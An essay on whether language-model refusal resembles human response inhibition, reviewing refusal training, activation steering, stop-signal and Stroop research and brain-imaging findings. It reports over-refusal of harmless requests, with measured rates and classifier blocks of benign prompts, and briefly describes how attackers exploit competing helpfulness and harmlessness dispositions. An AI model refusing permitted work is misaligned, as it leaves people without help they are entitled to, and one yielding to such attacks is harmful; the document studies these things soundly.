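# Whether an AI system's refusal has an analogue in human cognition, and the limits of neuroscience-inspired labels for model behaviour

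## What refusal is in a language model and what an analogue would be

Language models are programs that write text in response to text, and most publicly available ones decline some requests. A refusal is an output that declines a request, in whole or in part. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example in which a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. Mixing the two produces a toxic gas, and the model apologises and does not write the advertisement. It will write an advertisement for either product alone.

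There are at least three ways to describe that reply. One is that the model was about to write an advertisement and stopped itself. Another is that it judged the request wrong and acted on that judgement. A third is that it produced the text its training had made likely after a request of this sort. Researchers have begun to describe refusal with terms from psychology and neuroscience, such as behavioural control, pathology and response inhibition (withholding or stopping an action that is already prepared or habitual). Whether those terms fit depends on whether refusal has a human counterpart and, if so, which one.

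Whether refusal is described as a brake, a judgement or learned text matters most when a model declines a harmless request. If refusal is a brake, it is too strong, and tests that measure stopping in people might measure it. If it is a judgement, it is mistaken, and better information ought to change it. If it is learned text, the fix is to change the training examples, and we would expect refusals to depend more on a request's wording than on the harm in it. Everything a model writes is learned text, so the third description conflicts with the other two only if it is meant as a complete explanation.

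It is hard to choose between them from a model's behaviour alone. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, gave o3, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, two requests for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The model answered the drier request in full and refused the blunter one in a single sentence. If it had judged only the information, it should have responded the same way both times. But o3's refusal training centred on the user's apparent intent, so the difference fits a judgement of the user and mere sensitivity to wording about equally well. The written reasoning before the refusal includes the line "Under policy we must refuse", which sounds more like following a rule than like conscience or self-restraint.

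### How a model comes to refuse

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer has a network predict the next token (a word, a piece of a word or a special character) over an enormous body of mostly human text. The result is a base model, which continues documents. Lindsey and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku without its chat format on the opening "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", and the model continued with "pickleball". It had no information about Batkin, but a sentence that starts this way usually goes on to name a sport.

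Base models sometimes refuse harmful requests, even though this objective does not require it. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a 2024 post, reported that three base models declined an average of 48% of 100 harmful instructions, compared with 90% for the chat versions. The

claim in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) that base models do not refuse such requests was therefore too strong. Two of the three models date from after the release of ChatGPT, so their pretraining text may well have contained its refusals. The third, LLaMA 1 7B, was trained on older text and still declined about half the instructions, often by claiming that it did not understand or was not able to comply. People often refuse things in writing, and a network trained to predict writing learns to do the same. Developers can also strengthen this tendency deliberately. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026),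 adding regular safety reflections during pretraining cut the share of successful attacks on the base model from 9.9% to 2.9%, before any further training.

The model is then trained further on examples, and Yuan and colleagues describe how OpenAI makes them. The developers give a model a prompt, the relevant safety policy and an instruction to consult it, and the model writes its reasoning and an answer. A second model filters out unsafe answers. The developers then train the new model to produce the same reasoning and answer from the prompt alone. OpenAI trained o3 with an earlier version of this procedure, so its line about policy is weak evidence about what produced the refusal, because its training examples contained that kind of sentence.

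In the last stage the model writes many replies, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the high scorers more likely. The scores once depended on whether the model had correctly refused. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reward to a product:

r = h × s

Here s is the safety of the reply and h its helpfulness, each between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product. An unsafe reply with s = 0 gets no reward, however useful it is. A curt "no" is perfectly safe, but if its helpfulness is 0.1, its reward is only 0.1. A refusal that includes an explanation and a safe alternative might get 0.6. (The 0.1 and 0.6 are invented for illustration.) The reward therefore favours the considerate tone of modern refusals, so that tone is not evidence that the model is being considerate.

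The companies themselves describe the aim differently. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) has the model obey instructions except in specific categories that require refusal or a safe partial answer. Anthropic wants Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent", with a short list of absolute prohibitions, and a passage quoted in *Open Problems With Claude’s Constitution* has it decline openly, as a "transparent conscientious objector". These aims also affect how models word their refusals. According to Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, Anthropic uses the document that sets out its aims directly in training, through synthetic data and the ranking of responses. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sorted the refusals of 16 models by the reason given and found that most of the models justified themselves on ethical grounds. All three descriptions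 of refusal predict this result if the training data contains moral language.

A trained language model writes text by repeatedly computing a probability for every possible next token, picking one and adding it to the text. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually opens a refusal with "I apologize", so Lindsey and colleagues treat the first "I" as a stand-in for the initial decision to refuse. A refusal can also begin partway through a reply. When given a puzzle whose initials spell "bomb", the same model wrote the word, began to answer, and at the next sentence switched to "However, I cannot provide detailed instructions".

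A model can stop itself only if there is something to stop. It can prepare some of its output in advance. In about half of the poems they examined, Lindsey and colleagues found that the model represented a rhyme word before writing the line that led up to it. But a model that refuses to write an advertisement for bleach and ammonia has not already composed the advertisement and held it back. Experiments would have to show whether anything comparable to the rhyme planning happens before a refusal.

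### The vocabulary of model internals

A language model processes text in successive stages called layers, each of which computes long lists of numbers called activations. A direction is a pattern in the activations that researchers treat as an axis along which some property varies. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, obtain a refusal direction by averaging the activations over 32 prompts that call for refusal and subtracting the average over 32 harmless prompts.

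Steering means changing the activations along a chosen direction to see how the output changes. With x for the activations, r for the direction (scaled to length one) and α for the strength of the push, the researcher replaces x with

x + αr

and lets the model carry on writing. To remove the direction instead, the researcher subtracts whatever part of x lies along it, which gives x − (x·r)r.

A sparse feature is a unit that a second network extracts from a language model's activations. Each feature is active on few texts, so a researcher can often read those texts and label the feature, for example as "harmful request". This label is an interpretation and may be rough.

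A persona is the character in whose voice a model writes. In chat format, where the model speaks as an assistant, it answers the question about Michael Batkin's sport with an apology and a statement that it can find no record of him, rather than with "pickleball". Refusal can depend heavily on the persona even without chat training. A commenter on *Base LLMs refuse too* found that the base model Pythia 12B declined 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the speakers "User" and "Assistant", and all of them when the prompt described a helpful, detailed and polite AI assistant. Pythia is a weak model and many of these refusals were incompetent, so the numbers are weak evidence. Still, the network was the same under both prompts, so it is uncertain whether a refusal belongs to the network or to the character it is writing.

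### Kinds of refusal

A language model may refuse a request because it lacks the knowledge to answer or because answering would be unsafe, a distinction that *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) puts in its title. To compare the two kinds of refusal, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built pairs of prompts from shared templates. Both prompts in a pair might ask how to find a person's phone number, with one naming a fictional person and the other a real but sensitive target. Neither prompt should get a number, and the two replies may look much the same. Inside the models, the researchers found that the mechanisms behind the two kinds of refusal only partly overlap.

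The human comparisons differ just as much. Someone who does not know a phone number is not holding back an answer, so response inhibition is a poor analogue for refusals that come from not knowing the answer. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, inhibition even seems to play the opposite role, suppressing the refusal so that the model can answer. Lindsey and colleagues found "can't answer" features that appear to be active by default in conversations with the assistant and are suppressed by features for familiar people and topics. The researchers add that the mechanism they identified is only part of the explanation.

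Refusals for lack of ability belong with refusals for lack of knowledge. A request may need a tool the model does not have, or assume that the model has a body. Joad and colleagues also include requests that are too vague or incomplete to answer, where a sensible reply asks for the missing information.

Partial help is harder to classify. When Li and colleagues put 200 harmful prompts to their 16 models, 17% of the replies complied fully and 4% partly. OpenAI now trains its models to give what it calls safe-completions, which offer general guidance but leave out operational detail. Such a reply refuses part of the request, but not all researchers score it as a partial refusal. Yuan and colleagues treat safe-completion as a separate mode from refusing. Under the grading rules in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a reply is a refusal if it looks helpful but offers only surface-level advice and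 withholds the core of what the user wanted. The same reply could therefore raise the refusal rate in one study but not in another.

Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request. *Beyond Safe Data* gives an example in which a model called SafeLM declined a request on the ground that a Shakespearean style was not appropriate for a trip to Japan. The measured rate of over-refusal depends on the prompts used. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested six production models in August 2026 on several public collections of harmless prompts that look dangerous. The models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of prompts in XSTest, an older collection, and between 15.2% and 45.2% in FalseReject, a newer and harder one. Counting stock refusal phrases can overstate the rate. Across all of Jordan's prompts, this method put GPT-5 mini's refusals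 at 32.8%, while judges who read the replies put them at 20.9%, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers.

Some of what users experience as refusal does not come from the model. Jordan separates refusals written by the model from those caused by a classifier that can stop a request before or during the reply, or by a filter that checks the finished output. Across 7,664 prompts, the classifier in front of Anthropic's Opus 5 stopped 794, and the model wrote 790 refusals. On one collection of harmless prompts, the classifier accounted for nearly three quarters of the apparent over-refusal. Anthropic expects the classifiers around its later model Fable 5.1 to keep blocking some benign uses, out of caution. Such blocks are not outputs of the model, so they are not refusals in the sense used here and do not measure the model's self-restraint.

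### Four strengths of analogy

The claim that refusal is an analogue of response inhibition can mean several things, some much easier to show than others. Biology has clear examples of each.

The weakest claim is that the outputs look alike. A model's "I can't help with that" resembles a person's refusal, as one would expect given how many such sentences the model was trained on. This resemblance doesn't show what produced the refusal, just as an opossum's limpness doesn't show whether it is dead or feigning death.

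A larger claim is that two things play the same role. Gills and lungs both take oxygen into the blood, though they look and work differently. Making this claim about refusal requires saying what human refusal is for and showing that the model's refusal serves the same purpose in its own setting. A pharmacist who will not hand over a drug without a prescription keeps something dangerous from somebody who might misuse it, and a safety refusal plausibly does the same. But the pharmacist may have felt no urge to hand it over, so a model's refusal could share this role without being an act of inhibition.

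Another possible claim is that the same computation produces refusal in humans and in models. Such a match exists between two groups of weakly electric fish, one in South America and one in Africa, that separately evolved the habit of shifting the frequency of their signals away from a neighbour's to avoid jamming. Both work out which way to shift by the same steps, comparing small differences in the timing and strength of the combined signal across the body. To make this claim about refusal, a researcher needs a theory of the human process precise enough to predict the results of experiments, and evidence from inside the model that matching steps occur and affect the output. A shared activation direction or a suggestive feature name is far from enough.

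The remaining claim is that refusal in models and refusal in people share an origin, as a whale's flipper and a human arm both descend from the forelimb of a common ancestor. A model has no ancestors in this sense. The nearest equivalent is its training text, which includes many refusals written by people. The model certainly learns the wording of refusals from that text, but whether it also learns any of the process behind the wording is a separate question. The sceptical answer is extrapolation from text, meaning that the model produces the response its training text makes likely, without the process that produces it in people.

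I have ordered these by how much one has to find out before asserting them.

The order is not strict, since flippers and arms share an origin but do different jobs. Still, evidence for a weaker claim does not establish a stronger one. Transcripts in which a model declines just as a tactful person would are evidence about its outputs, not its computation, however many there are.

None of the four by itself shows experience, meaning that there is something it is like for the model to refuse. Inferring experience from a shared computation, for instance, also requires the premise that the right computation is enough for experience, which philosophers dispute. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* that Anthropic has entertained the possibility that Claude has some kind of consciousness or moral status. A politely worded refusal does not settle whether it does.

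## Experiments on how people stop a response

If refusal works like a brake, its human counterpart should be response inhibition, which psychologists have studied for decades with short computer tasks. In each task, the participant has a strong tendency to respond one way but sometimes has to do something else. The tasks differ in what the participant has to hold back and in what we can infer from a score.

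### Four tasks

In a go/no-go task, stimuli appear one at a time. *Evidence for capacity sharing when stopping* (Verbruggen and Logan, 2015) describes a version in which the participant responds to an O and does nothing for an X. Go stimuli usually appear more often, so responding becomes a habit. The score is how often the participant responds to an X.

The stop-signal task changes the instruction partway through a trial. *A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions* (Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard version, in which an arrow appears and the participant presses the matching left or right key as fast as possible. On about a quarter of trials, a cross replaces the arrow a fraction of a second later, which means "don't press". By then the participant has begun to prepare the press.

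In the Stroop and flanker tasks, participants respond on every trial. A Stroop trial might show the word GREEN in red letters, and the participant must press the key for red. Reading is so practised that the word interferes with responding to the colour. A flanker trial might show the row SSSHSSS, where only the middle letter counts and the surrounding letters are linked to the wrong key. Gärtner and Strobel (2021), in *Individual Differences in Inhibitory Control*, gave both tasks to 190 adults and found that the conflict slowed responses by an average of just under 50 milliseconds in each task.

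*Large-scale functional neural network correlates of response inhibition* (Zhang, Geng and Lee, 2017), a review of 225 brain-imaging studies, distinguishes three demands. Participants withhold a response they have not started in go/no-go tasks, cancel one they have started in stop-signal tasks, and select relevant information while ignoring the rest in Stroop and flanker tasks. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* (Loyant, Collins and Joly, 2025) notes that people often confuse the stop-signal task with go/no-go.

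People who expect a stop signal may also prepare for it by slowing down and waiting. Psychologists call this proactive inhibition, and they call stopping that begins with the signal reactive inhibition. Because waiting makes reactive stopping harder to time, Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues advise experimenters to keep stop signals to a quarter of trials and tell participants not to wait. Preparation seems to affect stopping as well as responding. *Proactively Adjusting Stopping* (2023) reported that people stopped faster when they had to stop often.

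The difference between the two kinds matters for refusal. A person who has decided beforehand not to discuss their salary doesn't need to interrupt an answer when the question comes up. A model whose training has made refusal likely for a whole class of requests is more like that person than like someone who suddenly stops an answer they have begun, if it is like either.

### The race between going and stopping

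A successful stop produces no response, so researchers can't time it directly. Logan and Cowan (1984), in *On the Ability to Inhibit Thought and Action*, addressed this problem with a theory in which two processes run in parallel. The arrow starts a go process, and the stop signal starts a stop process. The participant presses the key only if the go process finishes first. An error during the task can also start the stop process without an external signal.

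Write T for the time the go process takes and d for the delay between the arrow and the stop signal. The time the stop process takes is the stop-signal reaction time, or SSRT. Counting from the arrow, the stop process finishes at d + SSRT, so

P(response escapes) = P(T < d + SSRT)

The experimenter chooses d and can observe T on trials without a stop signal. That leaves SSRT. To find it, the computer lengthens the delay after every successful stop, often by 50 milliseconds, and shortens it after every failure, until the participant fails about half the time. At that point half of all go times are shorter than d + SSRT, which means that d + SSRT is the median go time. Therefore

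SSRT = median go time − mean stop-signal delay

Suppose a participant fails on half of the stop trials and has a median go time of 480 milliseconds and an average delay of 250. Stopping then takes about 480 − 250 = 230 milliseconds. According to *Inseparability of Go and Stop in Inhibitory Control*, researchers often calculate it this way. If the failure rate is not quite half, they can use a different point in the distribution of go times. Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues give the example of a participant with 200 go trials who fails on 45% of stop trials. The experimenter subtracts the average delay from the 90th fastest go time instead of from the median.

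Subtracting the average delay from the median go time separates stopping speed from general speed, which a simple count of failures cannot do. A slower participant with a median go time of 600 milliseconds and an average delay of 370 also has an SSRT of 230, so the two participants stop equally quickly even though one is much slower to respond to the go signal.

Stop-signal reaction time (SSRT) includes the time it takes to notice the stop signal. People sometimes miss the signal, and a few respond even when it appears at the same moment as the arrow they are responding to. The usual calculation treats these lapses as slow stopping, which makes the SSRT too long. A long SSRT can therefore result from poor attention as well as from weak inhibition.

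### When going and stopping interfere

The calculation applies go times from trials without a stop signal to trials with one. This is valid only if the signal does not affect the go process, an assumption called context independence. The model also assumes that the finishing times of the go and stop processes are unrelated on any given trial. Researchers can test context independence by checking the speed of failed stops. Only responses fast enough to finish before the stop process occur, so failed stops should be faster on average than ordinary go responses, and faster still when the delay is short. With an SSRT of 230 milliseconds and a delay of 100, for instance, no response should take longer than 330 milliseconds.

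*Design issues and solutions for stop-signal data* reports that in the large Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development study, failed stops took 456 milliseconds on average and go responses took 543, which is consistent with the race model. But 524 of the 8,464 children, or 6.2%, showed the reverse pattern, which the model rules out.

Bissett, Jones and colleagues (2021) looked more closely in *Severe violations of independence in response inhibition tasks*, using 14 datasets with 675 people. They compared each failed stop with the go response just before it, to control for participants' gradual slowing over the session. At delays under 200 milliseconds, failed stops tended to be slower than go responses. Delays of 200 milliseconds or less made up about half of the stop trials. When the researchers left out the short delays, the estimated SSRT fell in 24 of 25 conditions. They suspect that the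 go and stop processes interfere with each other when a person has to handle both at once.

*Proactively Adjusting Stopping*, however, found no violation in four checks, including the one that Bissett and colleagues used. Its go task was very easy, with arrows that matched the keys, and difficulty seems to matter. In *The Difficulty in Numerical Computation Impacts Motor Decisions in a Stop‐Signal Task* (2026), 32 participants compared numbers instead. Failed stops were 62 milliseconds quicker than go responses for the easiest comparisons, but only 21 milliseconds quicker for the hardest, a difference that was not statistically significant.

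The race model is therefore a good approximation for simple choices, but a worse one as the go task takes more thought. This weakens the case for applying it to refusal, where the go task is to write an entire answer.

### What the right prefrontal cortex does

Another way to identify inhibition is to look for the part of the brain responsible for it. The leading candidate has been the right ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, on the lower outer side of the right frontal lobe. Adam Aron and colleagues proposed that a module centred there sends a stop command to the brain's movement areas. Part of the evidence is an influential study, described in *Neural mechanisms of domain-general inhibitory control* (Wessel and Anderson, 2024), in which patients with more damage to the right inferior frontal gyrus, which belongs to this region, had longer SSRTs. By contrast, Adam Hampshire's group thinks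 stopping has no module of its own and is just one function of general-purpose control networks.

Researchers have trouble deciding between these views from imaging studies because a stop signal is also a rare and important event. A brain region that responds to the signal could be stopping the hand or reacting to something unexpected on the screen.

Xu, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Basis of Cognitive Control over Movement Inhibition*, designed a task to separate stopping from reacting to an unexpected signal. They scanned 21 people who had to move their eyes to a target as soon as it appeared. On 22% of trials, a coloured dot then signalled them to stop, and on another 22%, a dot of a different colour signalled them to continue. A triangle or square at the start of each trial showed which colour meant stop, and the rule switched every 8, 10 or 16 trials. The two signals were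 equally surprising, and each colour carried both meanings over the session.

The upper part of the region responded about equally to "stop" and "continue". A classifier using its pattern of activity correctly identified which of the two a dot meant 70% of the time, but identified the dot's colour only 51% of the time, which is chance. The lower part responded only to stop signals, and about as strongly when the person failed to stop as when they succeeded. The researchers instead found activity that tracked actual stopping in the frontal eye field, an area that controls eye movements. There the classifier distinguished successful from failed stops 65% of the time.

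They also recorded from single neurons in one monkey doing a similar task. Neurons in the frontal eye field changed their firing early enough to stop the eyes. Neurons in the prefrontal region responded an average of about 225 milliseconds after the signals appeared, but the monkey needed only about 80 milliseconds to stop. Xu and colleagues concluded that the prefrontal region handles attention to signals and their interpretation in context, and does not control the movement directly.

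Xu and colleagues' result for the lower part is not decisive evidence against direct control of stopping. In the race model, the stop process also starts on failed stops but finishes too late, so a region that started it would be active whether or not the stop succeeded. They allow that the lower part may register the intention to stop or pass on a stop command. The timing is better evidence against direct control, but it comes from eye movements in one animal.

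Wessel and Anderson, who favour a general inhibitory mechanism, also regard the roles of the prefrontal areas as unsettled. They are more confident about the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain. Recordings from inside the human brain consistently show that it is active during successful stops, and electrically stimulating it removed the usual effects of stopping on the motor system. The brain therefore has circuits that stop movements, but activity in the right prefrontal cortex does not by itself show that a person is holding something back. Concluding that it does would be a reverse inference.

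### One ability or several

If inhibition is a single ability, people who are good at one of these tasks should tend to be good at the others. Scores correlate only weakly, but that could be because each task also draws on other skills, such as reading or telling shapes apart. Researchers try to separate out those skills by giving people several tasks and estimating a latent variable, which is whatever the scores have in common.

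Friedman and Miyake did this in 2004 and found that overriding a habitual response and ignoring distractors were closely related, with a correlation of about .67. Resisting interference from old memories was separate from both. Kane and colleagues later found a similar correlation of .60 between two comparable abilities. Gärtner and Strobel tried to replicate Friedman and Miyake's result with six tasks, including the four described above except go/no-go. They could not fit a model to the data using the usual reaction-time scores. A model did fit when they combined speed and accuracy into one score, but only four of the six tasks contributed to it significantly. They also cite a meta-analysis of self-control measures that found moderate convergence overall, but it included questionnaires, and agreement was weakest for laboratory tasks of this kind.

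Even a substantial correlation between tasks may have little to do with inhibition. Hedge, Powell and colleagues (2021), in *Strategy and Processing Speed Eclipse Individual Differences in Control Ability*, point out that a cautious person, who waits for more evidence before responding, will look cautious in every task. They fitted a mathematical model to each person's responses in seven datasets of Stroop, flanker and similar tasks. The model has separate parameters for caution, how efficiently a person processes information, and how strongly the misleading information influences them.

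| What the model estimates | Average correlation between tasks |
|---|---|
| Strength of the misleading pull | .04 |
| Time at which the pull peaks | .04 |
| Efficiency of processing | .32 |
| Caution | .54 |

People were consistent across tasks in how cautious and efficient they were, but hardly at all in how they handled conflict. This could be evidence against a single inhibitory ability, or the conflict measures may simply be poor at telling people apart. One dataset used the same task twice, once with conflicting and non-conflicting trials mixed together and once with them in separate blocks. The two conflict measures correlated at only .04 and −.07, although both versions probably call on the same mechanisms. Hedge and colleagues also ran simulations in which they set what the tasks shared. Shared caution or speed could make scores correlate as strongly as a shared conflict mechanism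 did, and a shared conflict mechanism could produce almost no correlation. Correlations between scores are therefore weak evidence for or against a single inhibitory ability. None of the seven datasets was included to test stopping, so these results bear on the stop-signal task only indirectly.

Research on animals faces the same difficulty. Loyant and colleagues reviewed 143 papers and found that the common tests often lack validity and reliability, and that researchers still disagree about whether inhibitory control is one ability. In the most popular test, food is placed inside a transparent tube, and the animal has to go round to the open end instead of reaching straight for it. An animal may fail because it lacks inhibition or because it has never encountered a transparent obstacle.

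Troisi, Vernouillet and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking response Inhibition in animals*, tested young gulls on three tasks, and 87 birds took part in all three. In one, a bird had to walk around a transparent barrier to reach food. In another, a transparent lid covered the food, and the best response was to stop pecking at it. In the third, the bird was already heading for a bowl of fish when a seesaw covered that bowl and uncovered another. Because the race model treats going and stopping as separate processes, the researchers measured both.

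Birds that were quick to approach the food in one task were quick in the others, with correlations between .30 and .44. For the stopping measures, the researchers had predicted positive correlations between tasks with similar demands, such as stopping a repeated action, but found none. The only link they found was that birds that pecked longer at the lid also went closer to the bowl that no longer had food, and they had predicted no link between those two measures. Each bird did each test only once, so the measurements were noisy, but the approach times had the same limitation and still correlated. The piece of fish that the researchers left on the lid to get the birds started may also have rewarded some of the pecking.

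Wessel and Anderson, by contrast, use evidence from the brain to argue that people stop a movement and push a memory out of mind with the same mechanism. Together, 40 stop-signal studies and 16 memory studies confirm that the two tasks activate overlapping areas of the prefrontal cortex. These areas then interact with the motor cortex when people stop a movement, and with the hippocampus, which supports memory, when they suppress a memory. This is compatible with the weak correlations, because everyone could use the same mechanism in both tasks while differences in people's scores came mostly from caution and speed.

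### Effects that look like inhibition

*In Opposition to Inhibition* (MacLeod, Dodd and colleagues, 2003) questions whether some of these effects involve inhibition at all, which is a more basic doubt than whether they share one mechanism. MacLeod and colleagues object that psychologists use "inhibition" both for a drop in performance and for the process that supposedly causes it. They prefer to call the drop "interference", which describes what happened, and to keep "inhibition" for one possible explanation.

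MacLeod and colleagues illustrate this with negative priming. A participant sees the word RED in blue letters and says "blue". Next comes GREEN in red letters, and the participant is unusually slow to say "red". The standard explanation is that ignoring the word RED reduced the activity of its representation below normal, and it took time to recover. MacLeod and colleagues favour an explanation based on memory, in which "red" reminds the participant of the previous trial, where it was the wrong response, and the participant takes time to resolve the conflict. Both explanations predict a slow response, but only the standard one involves suppression.

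They accept that neurons inhibit one another, but they don't think this shows that thoughts do, just as the ion channels in neurons don't show that there are cognitive ion channels. Much the same argument applies to language models. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people suppress the "can't answer" features, but units in neural networks commonly suppress one another, so this doesn't show that the model as a whole is restraining itself.

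In a 2007 chapter, MacLeod limits the objection to cognitive inhibition, meaning the inhibition of thoughts and memories. The chapter accepts that people can start an action and then cancel it.

Defenders of cognitive inhibition also cite memory experiments in reply. In one kind, people learn word pairs such as "ordeal" and "roach", then see "ordeal" with the instruction not to think of its partner. They later remember the partner less well, which a sceptic could attribute to conflict between words at the moment of recall. But Wessel and Anderson cite two further effects that such conflict does not obviously explain. Suppressing a memory also impairs memory for unrelated pictures that the person saw 5 to 10 seconds before or after. When the unwanted memory is of an object, the object becomes harder to see in a later test. These results are good evidence that people can suppress memories,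 but they do not show that inhibition causes every slow response psychologists have attributed to it.

### What a comparison with refusal has to specify

A missing response is even less informative than a slow one, because there may have been no urge to hold back. Anyone who compares refusal with inhibition therefore has to say which task they have in mind, because the tasks imply different things about what happens before the refusal. (Researchers have given some of these tasks to language models, but a model's score on one does not show that its refusals work the same way.)

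The go/no-go comparison requires a strong tendency to comply, which the refusal overcomes. The stop-signal comparison requires an answer already in progress, so it fits Claude 3.5 Haiku's change of course after writing "bomb" better than a refusal that begins with the first word. It also predicts that the model should write more of the answer before stopping if the sign of danger arrives later. *The Point of No Return* (Logan, 2015) describes a stage of gradually growing commitment in people, after which a person can no longer stop an action. A model differs in that it can break off its reply before any later word, though it cannot take back words it has already shown the user.

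In a Stroop or flanker comparison, the model has to respond to what matters in a request despite features that favour a different response, but it doesn't have to stop a response. When o3 refused only the blunter of two requests for the same pyrotechnic details, the blunt wording may have acted like the letters around the H in a flanker task. On this comparison, the refusal would be the error, and better control would have meant refusing both requests or neither.

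Naming a task does not specify which account of it is meant. A comparison based on the race model requires finding two processes in the AI system and showing that their finishing times decide the outcome. On MacLeod and colleagues' account, the request would only need to bring up both a helpful reply and a refusal, with the system settling on one. Neither account covers how a person decides that a request is wrong, because in all of these experiments the experimenter tells the participant beforehand when not to respond.

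## Conceptual arguments: which human act refusal might resemble

Outside the laboratory, people usually have to judge for themselves when to refuse. Suppose a tenant whose lease forbids children has a baby and asks a language model how to keep the landlord from finding out, and the model declines. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) mentions a similar case of a user who wants to evade a housing policy that discriminates by family status.

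A person might decline a tenant's request for help breaking a lease in several ways. They might begin to answer and stop themselves, or they might have decided long ago never to help anyone break a lease. They might think it wrong to deceive the landlord, or work for a letting agency whose handbook forbids such advice. They might have given up trying to advise anyone. Whatever the cause, turning the tenant down would itself be an act.

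| Human act | What the model would need | What would count against it | What should affect the reply to the tenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping a prepared action | An answer under way and a process that cancels it | No trace of an answer before the refusal | A sign of trouble that emerges later should let more of the advice out |
| Deciding in advance not to act | A standing choice that settles the matter before an answer forms | Signs of a prepared answer | The topic should be enough, and the details should matter little |
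| Judging the request wrong | An assessment of harm and fairness that affects the reply | A different reply to the same facts in other words | Learning that the law forbids such leases |
| Declining, as a speech act | A request, and a reply that turns it down and commits the model | A "no" that commits the model to nothing | Who is asking should affect how the model says no |
| Following an employer's rule | A rule that the model applies whatever its merits | A refusal that outlasts the rule | A new policy that permits advice on evading leases |
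| Learned passivity | The ability to answer, and a history in which trying made no difference | A history in which refusing paid off | Success with similar questions |

These acts can overlap. An employee might start to answer, remember the handbook and stop. Declining describes what the reply does in the conversation, while the others describe how the reply came about.

### Stopping and not starting

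In the experiments on stopping, an outside signal told people when to stop. *Intentional inhibition in human action* (Filevich, Kühn and Haggard, 2012) is about cases where people decide to stop themselves, such as when someone has written an angry email to their boss, is about to click "Send", and holds back. The paper calls this intentional inhibition and restricts the term to late decisions, made after the person has prepared the action. Someone who never began to prepare it has made an early decision not to act, which ordinary choice between actions is enough to explain. The paper compares early decisions to go/no-go tasks and late ones to the stop-signal task.

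By this standard, a refusal that begins with the first word looks like an early decision. Even a late refusal might not qualify as intentional inhibition, which has to come from the person. Filevich and colleagues discuss tasks in which people apply a standing instruction, such as the Stroop task, and consider these closer to externally triggered inhibition. A model that applies its safety training to the tenant's message does much the same thing. *"Don't" versus "Won't"* (2014) also treats intention and timing as separate dimensions of inhibition, so a refusal could resemble human stopping in one but not the other.

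Intentional inhibition also doesn't remove the reason for acting. The person who doesn't send the email is still angry. If the model's refusal were of this kind, we would expect its tendency to help the tenant would persist internally after the refusal began, and researchers could look for that. Filevich and colleagues also associate intentional inhibition with an urge to act, a felt reason to resist it and often frustration afterwards, but a model's text is poor evidence for any of these.

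### Three arguments against the inhibition reading

A refusal is itself an output. In a go/no-go task, the participant should do nothing when an X appears, but a model refusing the tenant's request writes a paragraph. Refusal therefore looks more like choosing one response over another than like stopping one.

The same doubt arises about people. Mostofsky and Simmonds suggested in 2008 that brain activity in stopping tasks sometimes reflects a choice between acting and not acting. To test whether intentional inhibition is also just choice, Filevich and colleagues pooled 7 imaging studies of it and compared them with 11 studies of choosing actions and 21 of the stop-signal task. Intentional inhibition was associated with activity further forward in the middle of the frontal lobe than the other two. They take this as firm evidence that it is not just choice, but I think the evidence is weaker.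 The seven studies covered key presses, blinks, cigarette cravings, emotions and thoughts about a white bear, and two of them identified inhibition partly from moments when it failed. The difference in location shows that the tasks place different demands on people, but not that suppression is one of them.

A better reply is that people can stop and then respond. In *There Is No Free Won't* (2013), the same three researchers let participants choose between pressing a key at once and holding back briefly before responding, so every trial ended with a response. So the paragraph the tenant receives doesn't rule out a stop before it. But if the model does stop, the stop must be selective, because a model can refuse and go straight on to fluent advice about something else. When people have to suppress an action quickly, they may suppress other possible actions with it, according to *Evidence for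 non-selective response inhibition in uncertain contexts*.

The next argument is that a model that refuses may have no prepared response to hold back. Filevich and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in people. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) assumes that models do have such a response when it classes failures to refuse among "behavioural-control pathologies", in which a model wrongly inhibits or carries out something it has represented.

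One reply is that training may create a strong tendency to comply, because developers reward helpfulness. Millière (2025) argues in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* that fine-tuning leaves models with separate dispositions to be helpful, harmless and honest, and that attackers succeed by making one prevail over another. If the tenant's question triggers the disposition to help, the refusal has something to overcome. That would be enough for the go/no-go comparison, but the stop-signal comparison requires an answer already in preparation, not just a tendency to answer. When one of two competing tendencies prevails, the result can also be described equally well as "choice" or "inhibition".

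Another reply is that a model can break off partway, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did after writing "bomb". In Filevich and colleagues' theory of how people do this, one process carries out the action and adjusts it, while another keeps predicting its longer-term consequences and can halt it even after it has begun. A model that started to advise the tenant and then stopped might have something similar. However, it might break off simply because its half-finished advice resembles text that a refusal usually follows. In that case, the model would just have produced a different next token, without anything cancelling the answer. I think this is the strongest reason not to count every mid-reply refusal as a stop.

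The remaining argument, that a model has no reaction time, only affects comparisons that need timing. The race model, in which going and stopping compete to finish first, is one of these because it needs go times that vary from trial to trial. A standard language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, and the user's wait depends largely on the hardware and how busy it is. But experimenters score go/no-go tasks by counting errors, so a model could in principle show that kind of inhibition without any reaction time.

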